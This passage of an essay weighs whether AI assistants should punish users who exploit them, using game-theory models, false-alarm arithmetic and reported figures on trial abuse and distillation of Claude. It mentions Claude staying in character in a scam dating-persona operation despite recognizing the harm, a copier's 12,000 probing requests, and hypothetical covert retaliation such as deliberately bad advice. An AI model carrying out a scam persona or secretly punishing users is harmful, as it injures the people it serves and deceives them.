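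Stripe has given different figures for how common such abuse is. In an interview in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, Stripe said that about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies using its services came from people who repeatedly opened new accounts. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking* (Roberts, 2026) reports that one in six sign-ups came from people trying to steal computing time. The lower figure covers only repeat sign-ups, which may explain the gap. At an average loss of $8 per abusive sign-up, a company would lose $560 for every 1,000 sign-ups at the lower rate and about $1,330 at the higher one.

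Individual companies can differ greatly from these averages. One startup told Stripe that abuse had raised its cost of gaining a customer to $500. Another company converted one in 25 trial users into paying customers before it blocked fraudulent accounts, and one in three afterwards. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, 22 of every 25 earlier trials came from accounts that the company later blocked.

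The problem is also growing. Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives a later count of 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked at eight AI businesses in one month. At $8 each, they would have cost about $26 million, though not all of them would have led to a trial. Stripe sells the screening tool and estimates savings from what blocked accounts would have used, so the true losses could be lower.

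Some startups have responded by ending free trials, which also denies them to honest newcomers. An assistant that punished its users would do little to stop the abuse, because the fraud takes place at sign-up and the conversation that follows may look entirely normal.

Providers have published no comparable figures for paying subscribers who share an account or use it far more heavily than their plan was designed for. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind.

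### Copied outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but some also distill a rival's without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

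Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times February's total for all three companies. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic attributed another 23 million over the same months to Moonshot. Better detection may account for some of the increase. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign OpenAI found against its own models, which began in early July.

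Neither company has put a dollar figure on its losses. At an invented cost of one cent per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 million. But the main loss is the advantage a rival gains without paying for the research, which is hard for outsiders to price. Some of the cost also falls on Anthropic's customers, because the resellers who supply the copiers often use stolen cards and access keys.

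An assistant can't detect this kind of exploitation from a single conversation. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless until tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from coordinated accounts, and only the provider sees them all. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defenses cut the data that copiers obtained by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the working a model produces before its answer. If the estimate holds, the provider prevented most of the loss without retaliating against anyone.

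### Insults, and harm to people outside the conversation

No public figure exists for what insults cost providers. A user who swears at an assistant uses the computing time of a few messages and usually gains nothing, so most insults don't count as exploitation. If ten wasted messages cost a provider one cent each, again an invented figure, it would take 800 such conversations to equal one $80 refund. Abuse adds little to a provider's costs, though it may still be a reason to let an assistant end a conversation.

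Misuse that harms third parties can do far more damage than all other kinds of exploitation. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based studio that used Claude to pose as real people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting once they used up a quota. Anthropic did not estimate how much they spent.

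Retaliation here would have harmed the victims, who were the people chatting with Claude. The studio that profited took no part in the conversations, and its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm while reasoning but stayed in character, even though refusing at that point would have protected the user.

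Other cases in the report are so severe that an average would mean little. One criminal group that used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and stressed that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

### When one trick spreads

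An estimate based on ordinary months can miss the largest losses. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but copies of an assistant share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works once may work thousands of times. In the newsroom, a rule invented by a single journalist made everything free for everyone. Copiers have exploited these shared weaknesses deliberately. One AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests. The vast majority failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

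Such events can make up most of the average loss. The shop at the start of this section lost $3,200 in a normal month. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each month that a trick spreads online and 5,000 people each collect an $80 refund before anyone notices. The shop would then lose $400,000, so the 1% risk adds $4,000 to its expected monthly loss, more than doubling it. Losses can also arrive too fast for staff to react. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Fortune that fraudsters use agents to consume stolen computing time in minutes.

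The most serious argument that forgiving assistants do harm is that they don't penalize failed attempts, and finding a trick takes many of them. The journalist who sent more than 140 messages risked only her time. If failed attempts had unpleasant consequences, fewer people might look for tricks.

But once someone has found a trick that works, they can pass it on to people who never risk a failed attempt. The assistant won't punish those people if it doesn't realize they are cheating. Limiting the number of attempts would also make tricks harder to find, and limiting payouts works even against a trick nobody has detected. If the shop's refund system stopped at $10,000 a day until an employee reviewed the claims, the same trick would cost at most $10,000 before someone looked into it, instead of $400,000.

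## Checking whether the case for tit-for-tat applies to an assistant

Tit-for-tat punishes cheating by withholding future cooperation, so it can deter only users who expect to come back. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma determine how likely a return has to be for this to work.

### How long the relationship must last

Suppose a user plays the repeated game against a tit-for-tat assistant and cares only about their own points. After each round, there is a probability δ of another. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the user's last move, so one of three plans is always best for the user: cooperate every time, defect every time, or alternate, starting with a defection.

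A user who always cooperates earns R per round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, which gives an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A user who always defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A user who alternates takes advantage of how quickly tit-for-tat forgives. The user defects and gets T, then cooperates while the assistant pays back the defection, and gets S. The assistant now cooperates again, and the user defects again. This plan earns (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) in total, so cooperating is at least as good if

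R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. Tit-for-tat deters both plans only if δ is at least 2/3, which means the two sides meet at least three times on average.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
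| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat deters a user who always defects but not one who alternates between defecting and cooperating. In the linen shop, the alternating user is a customer who lies about one order, puts up with bad treatment on the next, and then lies again. An assistant that never cooperated again after one defection would need a δ of only 1/2, but if it misjudged an honest customer once, it would never cooperate with that customer again.

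The payoffs determine whether constant defection or alternation is more tempting. In the British laboratory games against GPT-5.2, constant defection was more tempting, with a threshold of 0.35 compared with 0.23 for alternation. Both sets of figures assume that nobody makes mistakes. However, *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) points out that two tit-for-tat players who take turns can't recover from an accidental defection until another accident happens.

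### Recognizing a user who cheated

An assistant can hold a lie against a user only if it notices the lie and recognizes the user when they return. Let r be the probability that it does both. If it does, it permanently stops cooperating with that user, who then gets P instead of R in every later round. Otherwise, the user carries on as before.

A single lie gains the user T − R immediately. The expected cost is the loss of R − P in each later round, multiplied by the chance of recognition, or rδ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

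r ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

The same threshold applies to a user who plans to lie on every visit until caught, because someone who gets away with a lie faces the same choice again next time.

With Axelrod's payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the threshold for r is (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, r needs to be about 0.11, so recognizing one cheat in nine is enough. At δ = 0.6, r needs to be about 0.67. At δ = 0.5 it needs to be 1, and for any lower δ even recognizing every cheat is not enough.

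Anonymity alone therefore doesn't defeat deterrence. Even if an assistant misses most lies and doesn't have anyone's real name, its regular users will still do better by being honest. Deterrence fails when relationships are short, or when users can easily abandon them. Someone who starts again with a new account after each lie keeps r close to zero, however long they use the service.

Axelrod's payoffs also make the gain from one lie equal to the loss from one round without cooperation, which favors deterrence. Suppose a customer lies to get an $80 refund, and losing the shop's goodwill would cost them only $5 per later visit because other shops also sell sheets. At δ = 0.9, deterring the lie would require an r of (0.1 × 80)/(0.9 × 5), or about 1.8, which is impossible because r cannot exceed 1. Even if the shop recognized every liar, losing its goodwill would have to cost $8.89 per visit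 to deter the lie. Deterrence has better prospects with someone who relies on an assistant every working day. If δ is 0.99 and the other invented figures stay the same, an r of about 0.16 is enough.

### Users who can change their names

Economists began to study disposable identities when online auctions and discussion groups became popular. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a large community whose members are paired at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the past behavior attached to a name.

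If names are permanent, players can keep everyone cooperating by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous period. But if players can freely take new names, a cheat can return in the next period as a newcomer with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out, she joined others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse.

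Cooperation can survive when members can change names freely if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established members will sometimes defect against them. Members then prefer to keep a good old name, because a new one would bring the same treatment. Genuine newcomers are also treated this way, although they have done nothing wrong. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave in each period, or to about 0.95 if a tenth leave.

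Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community whose members occasionally make mistakes can't do much better. Established members must be better off than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once and starting over as a newcomer. The most efficient way to create that gap is to move points from newcomers to established members.

A shop can place extra requirements on new customers without retaliating against them. If it asks them to return goods before it pays a refund, it is being cautious, not punishing them for something they did. Such precautions still burden honest people, as they did when startups responded to fake sign-ups by ending free trials for everyone.

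Entry fees would have the same effect as dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check that nobody received two, without learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. They compared the encryption to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a letter it can't read. People could then stay anonymous and still have a reputation to lose. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, also blamed the lack of accountability online on disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They suggested holding parties where each person who attended would get one pseudonym.

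Most AI services are far from this. The largest campaign to copy Claude used thousands of accounts, so losing any one would hardly have mattered.

### The game's assumptions and a real assistant

The thresholds for δ and r apply only where the repeated prisoner's dilemma fairly describes the situation. First, both sides must face a real dilemma in every round. Most customers have no reason to lie, and when one does lie, the shop can protect itself by refusing the refund. If its assistant then gives the customer bad washing advice, the shop gains nothing more and may lose someone who would have kept buying sheets.

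The game also gives each player their own payoff. When Fontana and colleagues had language models play it, the models' only stake in the points came from a prompt telling them to get as many as possible in the long run. An assistant loses nothing when a customer cheats, because the shop bears the loss. In one respect this makes an assistant's threats more credible than a person's. A shopkeeper may let a lie pass because a quarrel isn't worth the time, while a model trained to punish would do so even at a loss to the shop. But self-interest also gives the shopkeeper a reason to stop punishing once the customer's business is worth more than the grievance, and a model would stop only if it had been trained to.

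Tit-for-tat also needs memory. An assistant can usually follow everything in the current conversation, but it may know nothing about earlier ones. One could treat each exchange of messages as a round, and conversations that average more than three exchanges would then pass the 2/3 threshold. But users decide when a conversation ends, so they can save the lie for last. Friedman and Resnick avoided this problem by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will leave. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyzes games in which the players' own actions affect the chance that play ends for good. In such games, a reputation can be useless to a player even if the player is patient and the others observe every action the player takes.

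In Axelrod's tournaments, a program faced one opponent at a time and couldn't leave the game. But a user who loses one assistant's cooperation can try another, so the loss may do them little harm. An assistant also talks to many people at once, and they can tell one another which lies go unpunished.

In the tournaments, only the player being cheated could stop a cheat. An assistant works for an operator and a provider, both of which can set limits or close accounts. Friedman and Resnick advise communities to apply explicit, centrally enforced rules wherever possible, and offer their own analysis for behavior that such rules can't cover.

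### The case for a tough reputation

A supporter of deterrence can accept all of this and reply that tit-for-tat between two equal players is the wrong comparison. A model that follows one policy everywhere is more like a long-lived player who meets an endless series of short-lived ones. A particular user may never return, but later users may have heard how the model treated that one.

The standard example is the chain-store game, which Wolitzky (2024) describes in an MIT lecture, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. A chain has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either fights a price war, in which case both lose 1 point, or accommodates the rival, in which case the rival gains b points and the chain gets nothing. If the rival stays out, the chain earns more than 1 point and the rival gets nothing.

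In the last town the chain has no reason to fight, since there are no later rivals to deter. The rival in the second-to-last town can work this out and has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In theory, then, every rival enters and the chain never fights. But if rivals see even a small chance that the chain is the kind that always fights, an ordinary chain gains by acting like one, and rivals stay out until the last few towns.

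The result also holds for many other games. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that if opponents see any chance that a long-lived player will always follow the strategy it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player can earn nearly as much as if it had really committed. Each time the chain fights when rivals thought it unlikely, they become more convinced that it always will. Their confidence can't rise above 100%, so the chain can surprise only a limited number of rivals.

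That number is at most log μ / log q, where μ is the probability rivals initially assign to the chain being one that always fights, and q is the probability of a fight at which entering stops being worthwhile. If b is 1, a rival stays out once a fight is at least as likely as not, so q is 1/2. If μ is 1%, at most six rivals would have reason to enter. If μ is one in a million, the limit is still only 19.

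These numbers are small next to the millions of people who use an assistant, which makes the case for deterrence as strong as it can be. An assistant might have to punish only a few cheats before the rest gave up. Tit-for-tat can't deter one-time customers, but this threat could, because they would learn from what happened to other people. A trained model might even make a more credible threat than the chain, because it wouldn't have to pretend to be tough. It would keep punishing until the provider changed it, and anyone who doubted this could test it.

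Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) offers a reply to the objection that users can go elsewhere. In his models, someone who cheats one partner faces sanctions from others. He shows that a community can sustain cooperation in some cases even if its members know only their own experience. If everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically, any mutually beneficial outcome is possible. Customers who cheated the linen shop would then get a colder reception from other shops' assistants, so they could not escape the consequences by going elsewhere.

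### Moving first, and getting caught in time

Whether a threat works on someone who plays only once depends on who moves first. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between one long-lived player and a series of people who each play one round. If the one-time players move first, they may cooperate, because the long-lived player can punish them in the same round. If both sides move at the same time, or the one-time players move second, the one-time players always cheat, because they will be gone before any later punishment, and the long-lived player cheats too. In the strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues construct for their general result, everyone ignores what one-time players did wrong in earlier rounds.

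A tough reputation doesn't solve this problem. When both sides move at the same time, a one-time player earns more by defecting, whatever the long-lived player has committed to do. The long-lived player can then do no better than commit to defecting too, which earns 1 point a round. If the one-time player moved first, the long-lived player could earn 3 points a round by committing to repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

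In a refund claim, the customer writes first and the assistant answers, which seems to be the right order, but the assistant sees only the claim and not whether it is true. If it spots a lie immediately, it can respond before the customer leaves. If the shop discovers a week later that the customer's photo was fake, the customer may be gone with the money, and the shop is then no better off than if both sides had moved at once.

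An assistant that spots the lie in time can refuse the refund, but refusal alone deters less in the shop than in the game. A defector in the game who meets defection gets 1 point, which is 2 fewer than each player gets when both cooperate. A customer whose false claim fails still has a good set of sheets and is no worse off than if they had never tried. Suppose the shop catches 60% of false claims for $80. A liar then earns an average of $32 per attempt. To make lying unprofitable, each lie the shop catches would have to cost the customer about $53 (0.4 × $80 / 0.6). Supporters of retaliation are right that refusals alone don't impose that cost.

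### What other users can see

Levine and Fudenberg assumed that each new opponent observes everything that happened before, but conversations with an assistant are private. The public hears about a few of them through news stories and screenshots, and a screenshot of an assistant treating someone badly rarely shows whether the person deserved it.

Wolitzky's lecture also covers a later version of the theorem that doesn't require complete information. Opponents receive only imperfect signals of what the long-lived player did, so the player can count only on the response people would give to behavior they can't distinguish from its actual behavior. Hidden retaliation looks exactly like an ordinary error, so it would give the assistant a reputation for being unreliable rather than tough.

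Imperfect signals can also erode a reputation over time. A player with a good reputation is tempted to let standards slip occasionally because each lapse is hard to detect, and the lapses eventually add up. A model with fixed behavior doesn't face that temptation, but its provider does, and may soften the next version after complaints. New versions needn't destroy a reputation. Wolitzky describes research in which a small, constant chance that the player's type changes sustains reputation effects. Erosion is therefore less of a problem for a trained model than for a chain of shops.

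The people who take the most may also be the hardest to deter. The theorem concerns opponents who play once, but groups that copy models or resell stolen access come back repeatedly. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can fail against an opponent who also thinks about the future. Such an opponent may never give in because it suspects that doing so would only bring worse treatment later. Several variations of the model restore the result, but a provider couldn't assume that one of them described its opponents.

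The shop also differs from the chain in that it wants nearly everyone to come in, while the chain wants every rival to stay out. The shop's reputation reaches honest customers too, and they may stay away if they fear that the assistant will misjudge them. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that began verifying its members after a girl deceived the group for months. The suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

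### Who has to impose the consequence

The conditions on δ and r don't depend on who reduces the user's payoff. A customer deciding whether to lie compares the refund with the expected loss from getting caught, and losing an account is the same loss whether the assistant or the shop's staff made the decision. If a ban reduces a user's payoff from R to P in every later round, it deters that user as much as an assistant that stopped cooperating would.

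A provider may well be better at deterring exploitation than its model. It can connect accounts that look innocent individually, which raises r. It is also the long-lived player in the reputation argument, and it can publish its rules and penalties so that users don't have to infer them from rumors. The labels in Kandori's model are another reason to favor the provider, since assistants at different shops could shun the same customer only if a central authority kept a shared record and corrected its errors.

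A theoretical model also supports leaving punishment to specialists. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, compares communities that rely on members to withhold cooperation and communities that also have enforcers, who can punish people but lose something by doing so. If the enforcers' methods are effective enough, cooperation is highest when they alone punish an offender, once and severely, and everyone then goes back to cooperating.

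Additional punishment by the community would give offenders another reason to behave, but it wouldn't help overall because it would also reduce future cooperation, which is the enforcers' only reason to take on the burden of punishing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that relying on enforcers is safer. When the whole community punishes, one mistake can cause a general breakdown of cooperation, but with enforcers that happens only if an enforcer also makes a mistake.

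The argument about incentives only partly applies, because closing an account is far less of a burden to a provider than punishment is to the enforcers in the model. The argument about mistakes fits better, since a second decision-maker can catch an assistant's error before it harms the user. But the model's result depends on effective enforcers. When they are weak, the best arrangement combines their punishments with community pressure, which may include shutting the offender out. Someone who thinks bans hardly work could therefore use the same model to argue that assistants should join in the punishment.

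The best reason to think the case for tit-for-tat applies to an assistant is speed. An assistant can act during the conversation, while a ban that arrives a week later does nothing to a one-time customer. But the shop can also prepare an immediate consequence. Friedman and Resnick mention a bond that a user posts in advance and forfeits if a central authority finds that they broke the rules. They saw an advantage in entry fees, which require no such authority, because many people online distrusted central authorities. A shop already has such an authority, so its software could keep a deposit after a proven false claim without changing how the assistant treats people, although the deposit would also burden honest customers.

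A user with disposable accounts can escape both a ban and an assistant's grudge by switching accounts. The assistant could harm such a user only within the same conversation, for instance by cancelling another order, an effect a ban can't duplicate. But that threat deters only people who know about it, and they can protect themselves by making the false claim from an account with no other orders.

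A company might also hesitate to ban a paying customer, just as the British students often failed to carry out their threats. An automatic rule in the operator's software would solve that problem as well as a model that acted every time.

An assistant can add information, since it may notice a lie that nobody else sees. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ at 0.9, regular users do better by being honest once r reaches 0.11. If the provider recognizes 5% of cheats by itself and the assistant notices another 10%, their combined 15% exceeds that threshold, which neither reaches alone. The assistant doesn't have to punish anyone, because it can report what it noticed and leave the penalty to the provider.

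## Counting the innocent users who would be punished

An assistant that retaliates has to judge who has exploited it, and it will sometimes be wrong. Honest users far outnumber exploiters, so even a small error rate can mean that most of the people it punishes did nothing wrong.

### Most of the accused can be innocent

To use invented rates, suppose an assistant holds a million conversations, each with a different user, and 0.5% of the users (5,000) try to exploit it. Its detector catches 90% of the exploiters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users. It therefore flags 4,500 exploiters and 9,950 of the 995,000 honest users. About 69% of the flagged users are innocent, so an assistant that punished everyone it flagged would punish more than two honest users for every exploiter.

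Let p be the share of users who are exploiters, h the share of exploiters the detector catches, and f the share of honest users it wrongly flags. Then

innocent share of flagged users = f(1 − p)/(f(1 − p) + hp).

The table shows this share for other values of p and f, with h still at 90%.

| Exploiters among all users | 0.1% of honest users flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 92% | 98% |
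| 0.5% | 18% | 69% | 92% |
| 2% | 5% | 35% | 73% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 51% |

Catching more exploiters hardly lowers the share of flagged users who are innocent. In the original example, a detector that caught all 5,000 exploiters would still be wrong about 67% of the people it flagged. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but to keep the innocent share at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 22,000.

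Innocent users make up a smaller share of those the same detector flags when exploitation is more common. If 7% of users were exploiters, the share of repeat sign-ups that Stripe reported at AI companies, only about 13% of flagged users would be innocent. But repeat sign-ups happen before the assistant has any conversation to judge.

The assistant could also wait for a second check before punishing anyone. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both checks would flag 4,050 exploiters and only about 100 honest users. In practice, whatever caused an error in the first check will often cause the same error in the second. If the second check also flagged half of the honest users flagged by the first, 4,975 honest users would be punished, again more than the number of exploiters punished.

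A false alarm does less damage if the user can correct it. When the assistant asks for another photo, an honest customer can send one. If it secretly gives bad washing advice instead, the customer doesn't know there is anything to correct. Account bans also hit some innocent people, but those people at least know about the ban and can appeal.

### Why intent is hard to read

People often can't tell whether someone meant to let them down. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, give the example of someone who claims to have been too busy or too sick to help, which may or may not be true. An assistant that reads only text has even less evidence of what a user intended.

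An honest bank customer who misreads one digit of a recovery code and then corrects it leaves the same transcript as the suspicious caller in Pai and Xian's task. The bank can reasonably refuse both callers, since the honest one can prove their identity in another way, but punishing both would mean punishing the honest caller for misreading a digit.

A customer's history can mislead too. Suppose 2% of a shop's parcels arrive damaged. A customer who orders 50 parcels a year will average one genuine claim a year, while someone who orders two will average one every 25 years. A detector that flags frequent claims will flag the customers who order the most, unless it also accounts for their number of orders.

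Other honest users probably also run a higher risk of being wrongly punished. People who write in a second language may sound evasive when they just don't know the right words. Someone who uses AI to translate a real complaint may produce the same polished phrases as someone who uses it to invent one. An old phone may take photos that look edited.

An average error rate can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose 5% of honest users are especially hard to classify, and the detector wrongly flags 10.5% of them and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but more than half of its false alarms involve that 5%. The detector would also misjudge those users repeatedly, while most people would never notice a problem.

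### How one mistake becomes a feud

An honest customer who gets punished may retaliate, perhaps by exaggerating the next complaint, which gives the assistant a real offense to respond to. The table shows how far this retaliation can go in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The customer and the assistant both play tit-for-tat with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and each occasionally makes the opposite move by mistake.

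| Round | Customer | Assistant | Points for customer and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects by mistake | 1, 1 |
| 6 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 7 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 8 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
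| 9 | Cooperates | Cooperates by mistake | 3, 3 |

After the mistake in round 2, each player keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation, as in round 9, or to make both players defect, as in round 5. Once both are defecting, another mistake makes them take turns again.

In the long run, the customer and the assistant both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and take turns defecting in the remaining half. All four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. The mathematician Karl Sigmund describes this 25% drop in Discover's *Forgiveness Math* and notes that players who choose at random do just as well.

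Rarer mistakes only postpone the loss. If each player errs in 1% of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. If someone visits a shop five times, there is a 90% chance that neither side makes a mistake, so feuds threaten long relationships more than short ones. But tit-for-tat also works best as a deterrent in long relationships.

People in a conversation usually take turns instead of moving at the same time, which makes a feud worse. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, explains that when tit-for-tat players take turns, a single mistake leaves both defecting, each earning only 1 point a round.

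However, a feud continues only if both sides retaliate. If the customer ignores the assistant's mistake and cooperates, a tit-for-tat assistant goes back to cooperating too. The assistant can also end the feud by forgiving the customer.

### How much forgiveness reciprocity can afford

Forgiving every defection would remove the deterrent, but a player can forgive some of them. Martin Nowak and Sigmund studied this in 1992, as Grim (1996) reports in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their generous tit-for-tat always repays cooperation, but answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. EGTtools, a software library for game theory, gives the probability of forgiving as

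min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

In a very long game, this is the highest probability of forgiving, q, that doesn't make defection profitable. Someone who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R immediately. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which lowers the defector's payoff by R − S. Defecting once therefore gives no net gain if (1 − q)(R − S) is at least T − R, which is the first limit in the formula. Someone who always defects gets T whenever the other player forgives and P otherwise. That average is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is the second limit.

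With Axelrod's payoffs, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player should forgive one defection in three. A player should forgive less often when the relationship may end soon. If the probability δ of another round is 0.9, the lower limit falls to about 26%, and at δ = 2/3 it is zero.

Even this much forgiveness keeps feuds short. After a mistake, two generous players retaliate twice on average before one forgives. If 1% of moves are mistakes, each player averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

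Generous strategies have trouble getting established among cheats, though. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of 100 randomly chosen strategies and let successful ones spread. Most populations ended up always defecting unless they included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. That strategy first drove out the defectors and then lost ground to generous tit-for-tat. Sigmund told Discover that "it's good to have police but not to be police". Supporters of retaliation can fairly cite the need for police, but a shop's staff can do that job just as well as its AI assistant.

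Predictable leniency is easy to exploit. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. It finished 24th in the second because some new programs avoided retaliation by defecting every other round.

### A strategy that retaliates once

When players take turns, a strategy called Forgiver does well. It answers a defection by defecting once, then cooperates even if the other player defects again. Two Forgivers recover from a mistake within three rounds. Zagorsky and colleagues compared Forgiver with 25 other simple strategies in games of 100 rounds, with mistakes in 5% of moves. A player who cooperated lost 1 point, and the other player gained 3.

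Two Forgivers earned about 175 points each, while two tit-for-tat players earned about 105. A player who always defected against a Forgiver earned 148, less than it would have earned as a Forgiver itself. But the Forgiver lost 36 points against a constant defector, while tit-for-tat gained 5 and a player who always cooperated lost 80.

The researchers then simulated evolution from 10,000 random starting populations. In 77% of cases, a cooperative mix emerged in which Forgiver made up 83% of the population. Another 18% ended with a strategy that never forgives, and 5% with constant defection. Forgiveness did worse when cooperation was less valuable. When cooperating gave the other player only 2 points, the cooperative mix emerged in 33% of cases.

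Forgiver does retaliate, so the result doesn't show that an assistant should always cooperate. But its single defection can be as mild as refusing a refund, so a forgiving assistant can behave much like Forgiver.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle accidental defections, using 384 participants at Harvard. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main versions, the computer switched one in eight moves. Players learned when it had switched their own move but not when it had switched their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected by accident or on purpose.

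People were more patient when they couldn't tell whether a defection was an accident. The researchers compared error rates in games where cooperating gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up. Without accidental moves, players kept cooperating after 42% of first defections. They did so after 77% when one move in sixteen was accidentally switched, and after 66% when one in eight was. Players in the games with accidents were also more willing to return to cooperation after punishing someone. Many said they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

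The researchers estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix when one move in eight was switched.

| Strategy | Points per game if the benefit is 1.5 times the cost | Points per game if it is 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 28.1 |
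| Never cooperate again after one defection | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |

When cooperation was valuable, waiting for a second defection before retaliating earned only about 2% more than tit-for-tat. Not holding a permanent grudge brought a larger gain. When cooperation was worth little more than it cost, constant defection did best. In the high-benefit game, a strategy that defected first and then played patiently would have slightly outscored every strategy people used. Nobody seems to have tried it, but users who share tricks online might. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, reports that a 2016 replication succeeded, so the main finding appears solid.

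For a shop, the value of cooperation depends on what the customer wants. Washing advice costs the shop almost nothing and may save an expensive duvet cover, so the shop can give it even to someone it suspects. An $80 refund costs the shop about as much as the customer gains. The shop therefore has good reason to do what a forgiving assistant does, which is to be strict about refunds and generous with advice.

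### How readily language models retaliated

AI models have differed widely in how they respond to defection. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments between AI models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, using Axelrod's payoffs. Over five phases, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, so the results don't describe current assistants.

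The researchers told the models how likely the game was to end after each round. The table compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini cooperated right after being exploited | GPT-4o mini cooperated right after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 3% | 16% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2% | 19% |
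| 75% | 2% | 96% | 0% | 17% |

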